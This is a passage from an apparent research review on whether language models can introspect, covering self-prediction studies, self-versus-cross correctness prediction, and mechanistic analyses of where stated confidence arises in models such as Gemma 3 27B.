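Suppose a model states probabilities of 70% and 30% after reasoning, 90% and 10% when it answers immediately, and 60% and 40% when it predicts its reasoned answer. The divergence from the reasoned answer is about 0.15 for the immediate answer and 0.02 for the prediction. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were.

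Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. A simpler reading is that asking the model to predict a careful answer made it more careful, or just more moderate. They found that, in one layer of the open model Qwen3-32B, this request spread attention over more of the dilemma, and they suggest that it leads to a broader analysis. That would bring the predicted probability closer to the one the model gives after reasoning, even if the model did not predict its reasoning. The probability it gives after reasoning is also one that it writes down, which may differ from how often it would choose each option.

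### What ordinary fine-tuning teaches

Self-prediction may not need special training. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 general questions, using one of 50 randomly generated labels as the first or second word of each reply. No training example asked the model about itself. They then asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?"

After this training, the model could identify the words it had learned to write. The team restricted its output to the 50 labels, which made the task easier, but a random guess would still have been right only 2% of the time.

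Their explanation is that the model comes to treat its answer to a prompt as the answer to questions about that prompt. Fine-tuning strengthens the link between the text of a question and a particular word. When a new prompt includes the same question and asks what the first word will be, that link still leads the model to produce the word. The model doesn't need to represent itself as a separate thing with habits of its own. A useful control would be to ask Qwen what first word some other model would write. If Qwen gave the same label, its reply would show which word it associates with the question, but would not be a report about itself.

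The same effect could explain why GPT-4o's self-predictions followed its changed behaviour. The second round of fine-tuning taught the model new answers to ordinary prompts, and it might then have given those answers when a self-prediction question quoted a similar prompt. Here a learned association differs little from a readout, because in both cases the reply depends on what the model would actually write.

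Naphade and colleagues also compared models that they had not fine-tuned, on tasks such as predicting the first, second or third word of a reply. On average, a model predicted its own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). This looks like the advantage that Song and colleagues did not find, but the other models here were mostly from different families, and none was nearly identical to the model being predicted.

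### Simulation and self-monitoring

Binder and colleagues recognise that a model could succeed by self-simulation, computing the answer internally and then extracting the property it has to report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this is not introspection in a strong sense. They require the report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot account for, which self-simulation satisfies. They also require the report to come from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my answer was a guess". Self-simulation doesn't need such a state, because once the model has internally computed the answer "horse", extracting its second letter is ordinary processing of a word.

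They illustrate the gap with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably and has a direct causal link to the network's state, but it doesn't monitor that state as such. Accurate reports alone aren't enough to distinguish this mechanism from a more reflective one.

Singh and colleagues also object that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity, so these studies show which kinds of self-report researchers can induce. This objection weakens claims about what models are like before training, but it matters less here because the training aims to induce accurate reports. Self-simulation would be a good source for a user who wants to know how likely a model was to answer "Paris". A more practical concern is that a mechanism built for one task may not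 work on the next, as happened when Binder and colleagues moved beyond short outputs.

### Reporting preference weights

Training has carried over further in a study that asked models for preference weights instead of probabilities. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices based on random preferences, then asked the models to state those preferences. Each weight applies to a feature of an option and, like a token probability, describes something that drives the output.

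They invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of decision. "Macbeth" chooses between condos, for example, which differ in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the team drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The agent picks the option with the higher weighted sum:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the option's normalised value on attribute i. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and one condo is 0.3 higher than another on both. If the other attributes are equal, its score is 80 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.3 = 12 points higher, so Macbeth chooses it.

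The training data contained 50 choices per agent but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations that didn't include their earlier choices.

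The team fine-tuned the models a second time on examples of correct reports for half of the agents, then tested them on the other half. The final test used 100 new agents with new kinds of decisions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. No one had given the models preferences for these agents, so the models' choices reflected what they already assumed about such characters. The table shows the correlation between the stated weights and the weights estimated from choices.

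| Weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that the reports on instilled weights did not come from common sense. Those weights were random, so a model without the preference training had almost no basis for guessing them. The improvement from 0.54 to 0.74 is large given the limits of the design. The training examples used the target weights as the correct reports, even where the model's choices had drifted from them, so a model that stated every target weight exactly would have reached only about 0.84.

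The native weights are the more interesting case because the model had trained on neither those choices nor those reports. But these weights were not assigned at random, so another model might be able to guess them. GPT-4o's idea of what Valjean would want in a cereal probably shapes both its choices and its stated weights, and a model with similar ideas might state the same weights. The training may have taught the models to base their reports on whatever drives their choices. It may also have taught them how to answer this sort of question, for instance by using negative weights as readily as positive ones. Training a second model on the same reports and having it guess GPT-4o's native weights would help separate these two effects.

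Plunkett and colleagues themselves offer an alternative explanation. Fine-tuning a model to choose in a certain way may, as a side effect, have disposed it to describe itself correctly without introspecting. The model would retrieve a fact about itself, much as it retrieves facts about Macbeth. The researchers say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

This explanation works better for the instilled weights than for the native ones, which the fine-tuning on choices did not alter. Even for the native weights, a model could already have stored descriptions of the preferences it assumes. Such stored knowledge would help little with token probabilities, though. A model could memorise its weight on ceiling height because that weight stays fixed across thousands of choices, but its next-token distribution changes with every word, so it cannot have memorised how its probabilities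 divide between Paris and Lyon after a question it has never seen.

### Training on the probabilities themselves

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, to bring a model's stated confidence into line with its internal confidence, as reflected in its own probabilities. The training does not take into account whether the answers are correct. It builds on a measure that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024, the correlation between a model's stated certainty and the token probabilities of its answer.

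This target is easier to obtain than most others that researchers have used. It requires no answer key, as with the hedges that Eikema and colleagues train. When the answer is short, researchers can compute the target with a single pass through the network instead of repeated sampling.

Even a perfect report of a model's probability predicts correctness only as well as that probability does, as is also true of uncorrected answer frequencies. A user who took the reported probability for the chance that the answer is right could be badly misled.

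For a reasoning model, which probability it learns to report matters as much as how it is trained. In one of Damani and colleagues' models, final answers had an average token probability of about 0.99, so a model that learned to report this number accurately would say 99% almost every time. The probability of an answer across many chains of reasoning would be a more useful target, but estimating it would again require the extra compute of sampling those chains.

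Fine-tuning a model to state its probabilities can also change those probabilities, so labels measured before training describe an earlier version of the model, as they did for P(IK). Anyone testing the model's reports would have to measure the probabilities again after training.

Even a close match would not show where the number came from. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which untrained models had to predict labels computed from their own activations. The labels sorted cases into three groups by how strongly the model favoured a learned fact over a false claim in the prompt. Given 30 examples in its prompt, Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of these labels with 48% accuracy. A linear classifier given only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%, although it had more examples to learn from.

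A model trained on its own token probabilities could likewise learn which names and questions tend to spread its probability across several answers. It would then state numbers close to its actual distribution without accessing that distribution.

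## Whether another model can learn to make the same report

The self-versus-cross test checks whether another model can match the accuracy of a model's predictions about itself. Researchers have run versions of it on correct answers, changes in behaviour and written explanations. Most found that the model had little or no advantage in predicting itself, although several of the experiments could easily have missed a modest one.

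### Judging an answer and judging a model

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 20,000 answers labelled correct or incorrect. The trained model reads a question and a proposed answer, and the probability it assigns to a token meaning "yes" is taken as the probability that the answer is correct. Training on about 1,000 labelled answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

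Kapoor and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, and Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at telling LLaMA's right answers from its wrong ones. A classifier given only general-purpose text embeddings roughly matched a probe on a model's own activations, although adjusting the model's weights did much better than either. The researchers conclude that estimates of whether an answer is correct are probably not specific to one model, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had linked the ability to make them to self-knowledge.

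The team also tested how much of the skill comes from recognising hard questions. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so the model could learn only which kinds of question tend to go with mistakes. This model did about as well as a probe on frozen activations, but clearly worse than the model trained on the real answers. The model trained on the real answers therefore also uses how well the answer fits the question.

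Judging an answer favours whichever model has learned more about the subject. Suppose LLaMA answers that a chemist died in Lyon, and Mistral has learned that it was Paris. Mistral can mark the answer wrong without any information about LLaMA. Lyon was LLaMA's best guess, so even perfect access to its own state would reveal only how unsure it had been. Mistral 7B was generally the stronger of the two models, so its success doesn't show whether LLaMA had private information.

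### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao and colleagues therefore ran the comparison in two versions, one giving the predicting model the full reply and the other giving it only the question and the name of the model that would answer. They used Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers and the same layer width, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. They trained each model on about 10,000 MMLU questions to predict its own correctness and, separately, the other's, then tested it on about 3,500 more.

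| Model being predicted | Predictor | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUROC | With reply: accuracy | With reply: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When the reply was visible, Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did. Qwen is also the stronger model, answering 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with Llama's 78.3%. It ranked Llama's answers more accurately than its own, possibly because it can spot Llama's mistakes but tends to repeat its own when it checks them.

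Without seeing the reply, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. Neither figure shows much skill, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always said "yes" would score about the same. The accuracies for predicting Qwen's correctness are also close to Qwen's own success rate.

A model can't score well on AUROC by always saying "yes". By this measure, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama, but Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen. Averaged over the two targets, the advantage of self-prediction was about 0.013, the same as for the two models of 2022. The same calculation gives 0.005 and 0.009 for the two pairs of smaller models for which Xiao and colleagues report AUROC.

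All three averages are positive, but they are no larger than the variation between runs. The paper gives two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself from questions alone, 0.719 in one comparison and 0.730 in another. The paper's claim that models have "little to no" privileged information about their correctness is fair, but the data don't distinguish a small amount from none.

When the reply is visible, the average result reverses, and other models judge the reply better than the model that wrote it. They lead by 0.014 to 0.017 in the two pairs with published AUROCs. Another model brings different knowledge to the answer, whereas a model checking its own work is likely to repeat its mistake.

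### One predictor for eight models

An outside model might better predict whether another model's answers are correct if it learns from several models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to make a Generalized Correctness Model. This model reads the question, the reply and the name of the model that wrote the reply. They compared it with specialists, copies of Qwen3-8B each trained on the record of a single model.

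| Model being predicted | Specialist: AUROC | Generalized: AUROC | Specialist: ECE | Generalized: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in training) | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B (not in training) | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

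The generalized model ranked answers better than the specialist for all eight models in its training data, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. It also matched or beat specialists on two models whose records were not in its training data. Part of its lead came from longer training, since it trained on eight times as many examples as each specialist. When the team trained both kinds of predictor for Llama3.1-8B until they began to overfit, the gap narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018.

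These results show that other models' mistakes help predict a given model's mistakes. They are weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because the specialists were also outsiders, except when the target was Qwen3-8B. In that case, the generalized model started from the same weights as the specialist, so it could have used the same private information.

Most of what the generalized model learned seems to apply to any model. When it made predictions about Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 when it also saw which option Llama chose, and 0.890 with the full reply. Hiding the target's name from the version that saw only the question and chosen option lowered its AUROC by only 0.005. The gain from the full reply suggests that wording and reasoning contain useful clues. A hesitant phrase may reflect the state of the model that wrote it, but any model that reads the reply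 can use that clue.

The generalized model's calibration transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked Llama3.1-8B's trivia answers as well as a specialist trained on trivia did (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against the specialist's 0.023. Fitting a smooth curve from its confidence to the observed accuracy, using 5% of the trivia data, reduced ECE to 0.031 and left the ranking unchanged, so the error was mainly in the scale of the confidences, as with several of the trained confidence reports.

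### How agreement hides a difference

Because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, an overall score can hide a real self-advantage. Suppose that on 20% of questions, exactly one of two models is right. On those questions, a model predicts its own success with 55% accuracy and the other model predicts it with 50%, while on the rest they predict it equally well. The overall difference is only one percentage point. With 3,500 test questions, an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so an experiment the size of the Llama and Qwen comparison could easily miss the difference.

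For whole subjects, there is almost nothing private to find. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it. Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of other models, and let c be the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share specific to the model is:

1 − (r / c)²

For success rates across academic subjects, this share was about 0.04. Models largely find the same subjects hard, so the average of the other models' success rates predicts a model's own rate very well. Averaging over a subject hides differences between individual questions, so a model could still have private information about those, such as whether it remembers a particular date.

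Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's activations do, using questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. They trained their probes on all the questions and applied this restriction only at the test stage. If they had trained only on the restricted set, where one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, a probe on the other model's activations could have predicted that model's own correctness and inverted the result. On TriviaQA, the restriction left between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models.

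The self-advantage that this method revealed on factual questions, and its absence in mathematics, also appeared with non-linear probes. The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations close:

(own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

An improvement from 0.50 to 0.525 would count as 5%. These figures are averages over layers, which shrinks an advantage that appears only in later layers. With the best layer for each model, and a 32-billion-parameter model added to the comparison, the factual advantage ranged from 0.005 to 0.081 in AUROC.

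On the school mathematics questions, the best-layer results favoured outsiders by 0.09 to 0.145 for three of the four models, so they show no sign of a hidden self-advantage. The size of the gap is uncertain because the disagreement sets for the three smaller models contained only 142 to 216 questions.

Much of the factual signal seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. In another experiment, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's activations for that list. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance, but on school mathematics they fell to chance. This familiarity could be partly private to each model because models have memorised different facts.

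The difference between facts and mathematics may also come from the length of the answers. The models could write at most 32 tokens to answer a factual question but up to 2,048 to solve a mathematics problem. The probes read the models' activations before they began to answer, when most of a long derivation was still to come. Researchers could separate the effects of subject and length by testing factual questions that need long reasoning and mathematics questions with immediate answers.

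The question-only test on Llama and Qwen has the same limitation. The predictor had to answer "yes" or "no" with its first token, while the replies it had to predict averaged about 200 tokens across the eight models, and some mathematics replies exceeded 1,000. Xiao and colleagues also took the confidence from the probability of "yes" rather than asking the trained models to state it. Reading a token probability should make private information easier to detect, because the model doesn't have to turn its estimate into a written number. Since the test found no clear advantage in this format, a large advantage in stated confidence is less likely. But a model that wrote out some reasoning before stating its confidence might do better, and this experiment didn't allow that.

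### Predicting the effect of an edit

Correctness is an awkward target for tests of self-knowledge because it depends on the world as well as the model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a target that depends only on the model. They tested whether editing the prompt would change how often the model behaves in a certain way. This is close to asking about answer probabilities, since the researchers find the correct reply by sampling the model before and after the edit.

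In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function that returns random numbers. When the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", Gemma misstated the range of possible outputs in 26 of 30 samples. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made that error in only one of 30. The original names apparently misled Gemma, although they didn't affect what the code did.

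An automated investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, found thousands of such behaviours in real conversations and tested edits that might explain them. The team turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing.

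In the self-versus-cross test, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on 23,944 claims about Qwen and, separately, on 23,944 claims about Llama. Each predictor read the original conversation and a claim, then answered yes or no. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model trained on the same claims. All four trained predictors approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no training on the task. A capable reader could therefore get most of the usable information from the conversation.

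In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop training from changing the behaviour that Qwen had to predict. They added a penalty that kept its ordinary token probabilities close to those of the original model, but Qwen's predictions did not improve. Changes in Qwen's behaviour were therefore probably not hiding a self-advantage.

The result conflicts with an earlier finding by Belinda Li, Carl Guo and colleagues, who found a self-advantage with the same two models in a narrower task, where the edit always removed a hint planted in the prompt. Binder and colleagues had found none in that kind of task with a different pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can benefit from any private signal. This learning is quick with a single kind of edit, but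 24,000 examples may not be enough for thousands of unrelated behaviours. If so, the correctness predictors, which were trained for one pass over about 10,000 examples, may also have been trained too briefly.

### Explanations and the model that wrote them

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find a self-advantage, in models that had no special training for the task. They asked each model to make a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. A second model then had to predict what the first would say about a similar patient, who differed in at most two features. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

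gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful in all five families, by between 1.7 percentage points of gain (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5), and all the confidence intervals exclude zero. The published ranges suggest that the predictors were right about 70% of the time without an explanation, so the advantage is small in practice, at roughly one extra correct prediction per hundred.

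Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that most of these models write before they answer. A model can use that reasoning when it explains itself, but the outsider cannot see it. The Gemma models don't write out reasoning first and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

The outsider was also at a disadvantage unrelated to internal states. It was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the first model's, and it had no record of how the first model judged other patients. Suppose one model relies heavily on age and another on cholesterol, and both diagnose the same man with heart disease. Each will tend to mention the factor it usually relies on, so the first model's explanation helps to predict its next diagnosis. But an outsider could learn about the emphasis on age from a few hundred of that model's past diagnoses. The trained outsiders in the experiment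 on prompt edits had nearly 24,000 examples to learn from, so they didn't have this disadvantage. The two results are compatible because a model's explanation can contain information about its habits that an outsider lacks at first but could learn from enough examples.

Without training or a written answer to explain, models seem to have even less knowledge specific to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better with that model's behaviour, at 0.35.

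Averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors, so that comparison favours the other models. A fairer test is whether each model's predictions match its own behaviour better than they match the behaviour of other models. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about the model itself worked just as well and reduced a bias toward flattering answers. Larger models showed no clear improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

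Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on its own records. The models got better at the kind of self-prediction they had practised, but the gains didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour they were meant to predict. The researchers suggest that training can connect a report to what a model computes while processing a single prompt, which includes much of its response. The model doesn't compute its rate of some behaviour across hundreds of situations at any one time, so training can only teach it that rate as a fact, which would explain the narrow gains.

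If this is right, a model is more likely to be able to report its probability of giving a particular short answer to the current question than its success rate on questions of that kind. This would also help explain why the clearest evidence that models have private information about whether their answers are correct comes from factual questions with answers of a few words.

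## Where inside the model stated confidence comes from

Comparing a model with an outsider can show that its report contains private information, but not how the model arrives at the number. To find that out, researchers have to alter the activations behind the report. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind have done the most detailed work of this kind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They prompted Gemma for its confidence without training it to report it, so their results describe what a model does before any such training.

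### Stored in advance or worked out on request

The first question is when the model computes its confidence. It might do so only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might assess each answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it on request. The second question is whether the stated number restates the answer's token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of the answer.

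The main prompt contains a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and an instruction to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with a colon, after which Gemma writes its choice. Gemma got 77% of the questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

The line break comes after the answer but before the request for a rating, and each position in the network can draw only on the text before it. So if the activations at the line break contain a confidence signal that affects the rating, Gemma must have computed that signal before processing the request.

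### Altering one position at a time

The team first used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations at one position. To find the pattern, they averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern reflected Gemma's confidence and not whether its answers were right. Adding the pattern should raise the rating, and subtracting it should lower the rating.

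| Position steered | Effect on the rating | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None | – |
| First token of the answer | None | – |
| Line break after the answer | Strong | 21–25 |
| Next token after the line break | None | – |
| Colon just before the rating | Strong | 30–35 |

Steering the last token of the answer also worked, but this result is harder to interpret because that token is part of the answer.

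Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it brought back none. Leaving the answer intact and replacing the activations at the line break with an average disrupted the rating only partly.

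The swap experiment is the most convincing of these tests because it rules out the possibility that the line break merely stores the answer. When the team replaced the line-break activations of a high-confidence answer with those of a low-confidence one, leaving the question and answer unchanged, the confidence rating fell. The reverse swap raised it, and both effects were largest around layer 26. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had no directional effect.

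### The route from answer to rating

A position in the network gets information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can block particular links between positions. Kumaran and colleagues blocked such links while using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, and measured how often the rating changed.

Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant link did. Blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Gemma therefore seems to gather confidence from the answer's tokens, store it at the line break and retrieve it some layers later.

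Information about the answer also reaches the confidence rating by routes other than the line break. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the final colon, and blocking the direct link between them had no effect. Blocking every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could read it. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant mechanism but not the only one. There is better evidence that other mechanisms contribute than that stored confidence is dominant.

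The prompt also limits how well the experiments support the claim that models assess their answers automatically. It begins with a statement that Gemma will see an answer it gave earlier, which may lead Gemma to evaluate the answer before it is asked for a rating. The experiments show that Gemma forms a confidence signal before that request, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question in ordinary use.

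The main results held for two other datasets, for ratings from 0 to 100, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. They also mostly held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. In Magistral, information about confidence built up over the reasoning and peaked at the last reasoning token. Disrupting the line break alone had no effect, probably because the same information could still reach the final colon from the reasoning.

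### What the stored signal contains

Gemma's last-layer activations at the colon before the answer determine the probabilities of the answer's first token, so a confidence rating that came straight from those activations should change when they do. Steering, patching and averaging at this position all left the rating unchanged. This is good evidence that Gemma's stated confidence does not come straight from this position. But later positions might still encode how expected each answer token was, so token probabilities could still influence the rating.

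Kumaran and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation in stated confidence the token probabilities could explain. They fitted one regression to the probabilities alone and another to the probabilities together with the activations at the line break. The difference is the part that only the activations explain:

R²(activations only) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained 8.4% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Six summaries of the tokens' log-probabilities, including the lowest and highest, together explained 10.0%. Adding the activations from layer 40 explained a further 38%. For comparison, the ratings Gemma gave the same answers under a slightly different prompt explained 40%.

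So Gemma mostly doesn't read its stated confidence from the token probabilities of the answer it wrote. Its confidence could still reflect the probability of the answer across all wordings, because the six summaries describe only one wording and others can hold part of that probability. Testing this would require adding another measure to the six summaries, the share of sampled answers that agree with the one given.

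The weak link between stated confidence and token probabilities also appears in models other than Gemma. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across 30 models and ten tasks, and calls stated confidence a "lossy channel" from internal confidence. The link tended to be closer for easier tasks and stronger base models. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised the stated numbers without making them track the probabilities more closely. The results from Gemma suggest that stated confidence, besides losing some information, also draws on something the token probabilities don't contain.

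However, a separate evaluation of the answer doesn't have to rely on information that only the model has. Another model could judge the same question and answer, as the other models that Xiao and colleagues trained did.

### What training changes

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that training only teaches a model to express a useful confidence signal it already has. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. The reward for a stated confidence q is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out.

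Accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but average confidence fell from 87% to 40%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, below the 0.23 that results from always stating the average accuracy. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 in the main test. In a separate test on five datasets, it fell from 0.408 to 0.119 overall, but only from 0.242 to 0.211 on TriviaQA.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often the model succeeded over repeated attempts at each question. Before training, it succeeded 24% of the time on questions where it stated at least 70% confidence. After training, that figure was 78%. So besides lowering the model's stated confidence, training added information to it about which questions the model was likely to succeed on. The model might have had that information all along, or training might have taught the model to compute it.

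Several measurements support the first explanation. The logit lens treats the activations at each layer as if they came from the last layer, which shows which confidence number they make most likely. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high numbers for both right and wrong answers. In the trained model, the late layers shifted it to low numbers for many wrong answers. Guo and colleagues also compared the two models' token probabilities at every position. Per token, the probabilities changed much more for the confidence digit than for the reasoning, and they hardly changed for the label before the digit.

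They then compared the geometry of the two models' activations at the confidence digit, using a similarity score that is 1 when the geometry is identical. The score was close to 1 in every layer. The team also trained another copy of Llama to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. That copy's weights changed by a similar amount, but its activations at the marker diverged steadily from the original's in the late layers, so the similarity at the confidence digit wasn't due to unusually small weight changes.

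These results are consistent with the idea that training mainly changes a late step that turns an existing signal into a number, but they are not strong evidence for it. The logit lens shows where a number becomes visible, not where the network computes it. The similarity score covers the overall pattern of activations, so it could stay near 1 even if a small part that matters for confidence had changed. Replacing activations at random points in the reasoning had more effect than replacing them at the confidence digit, which had almost none. The researchers interpret this as the model building up its confidence across the reasoning, but they call the result suggestive. They also ran each training set-up only once. A more direct test would put the original model's mid-layer activations into the trained model and check whether its late layers still produced well-calibrated numbers.

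Training can also determine which signal a report follows. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, the untrained models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the prediction from a trained output. But on medical topics left out of training, the prediction from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with how concentrated its probability was on one option (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It therefore overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option.

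This is much closer to a report of the model's own answer distribution than Gemma's ratings were. The difference may be because Gemma had an answer to evaluate, while these models made their predictions before answering, from a question with a list of options.

### Components that write high confidence

Guo and colleagues describe a late step that gives almost every answer a high confidence number before the model is trained to state its confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce such numbers in two 3-billion-parameter models without this training, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its bias toward high confidence as the average logit of six high numbers minus the average logit of six low ones.

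The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one before asking for its confidence. They kept the cases where this substitution sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers, and traced which components caused the difference. These components were mainly in the middle and late layers of both models and were largely the same across datasets. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

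Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these components respond to the truth. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, Qwen answered "architect". The researchers replaced such answers with four kinds of alternatives.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
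| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered the preference almost as much as the correct one did, and the same components caused both effects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components produce high confidence for whatever answer the model has committed to, right or wrong.

The components seem to distinguish the model's own answer from any other, without registering how improbable the other answer is. In the table, replacing the original answer lowered confidence, as we would expect if the report tracked the answer probability, since the model chose the original and was presumably less likely to give any of the replacements. But unrelated answers lowered confidence only slightly more than related ones, even though "board game" must be a far less likely occupation than "priest".

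The finding that stated confidence does not depend on whether the answer is correct is also limited to the cases Zhao and colleagues selected. They excluded questions where inserting the correct answer raised the model's confidence. When they traced the components behind that increase in Qwen, none of the top ten was among the top ten for the main cases. Qwen therefore has other components that help raise confidence when the correct answer is inserted.

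Weakening the ten main components improved calibration on full datasets. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. But a standard rescaling of the stated numbers achieved a lower ECE in all four comparisons the paper reports, so much of the improvement may have come from removing a general push toward high numbers.

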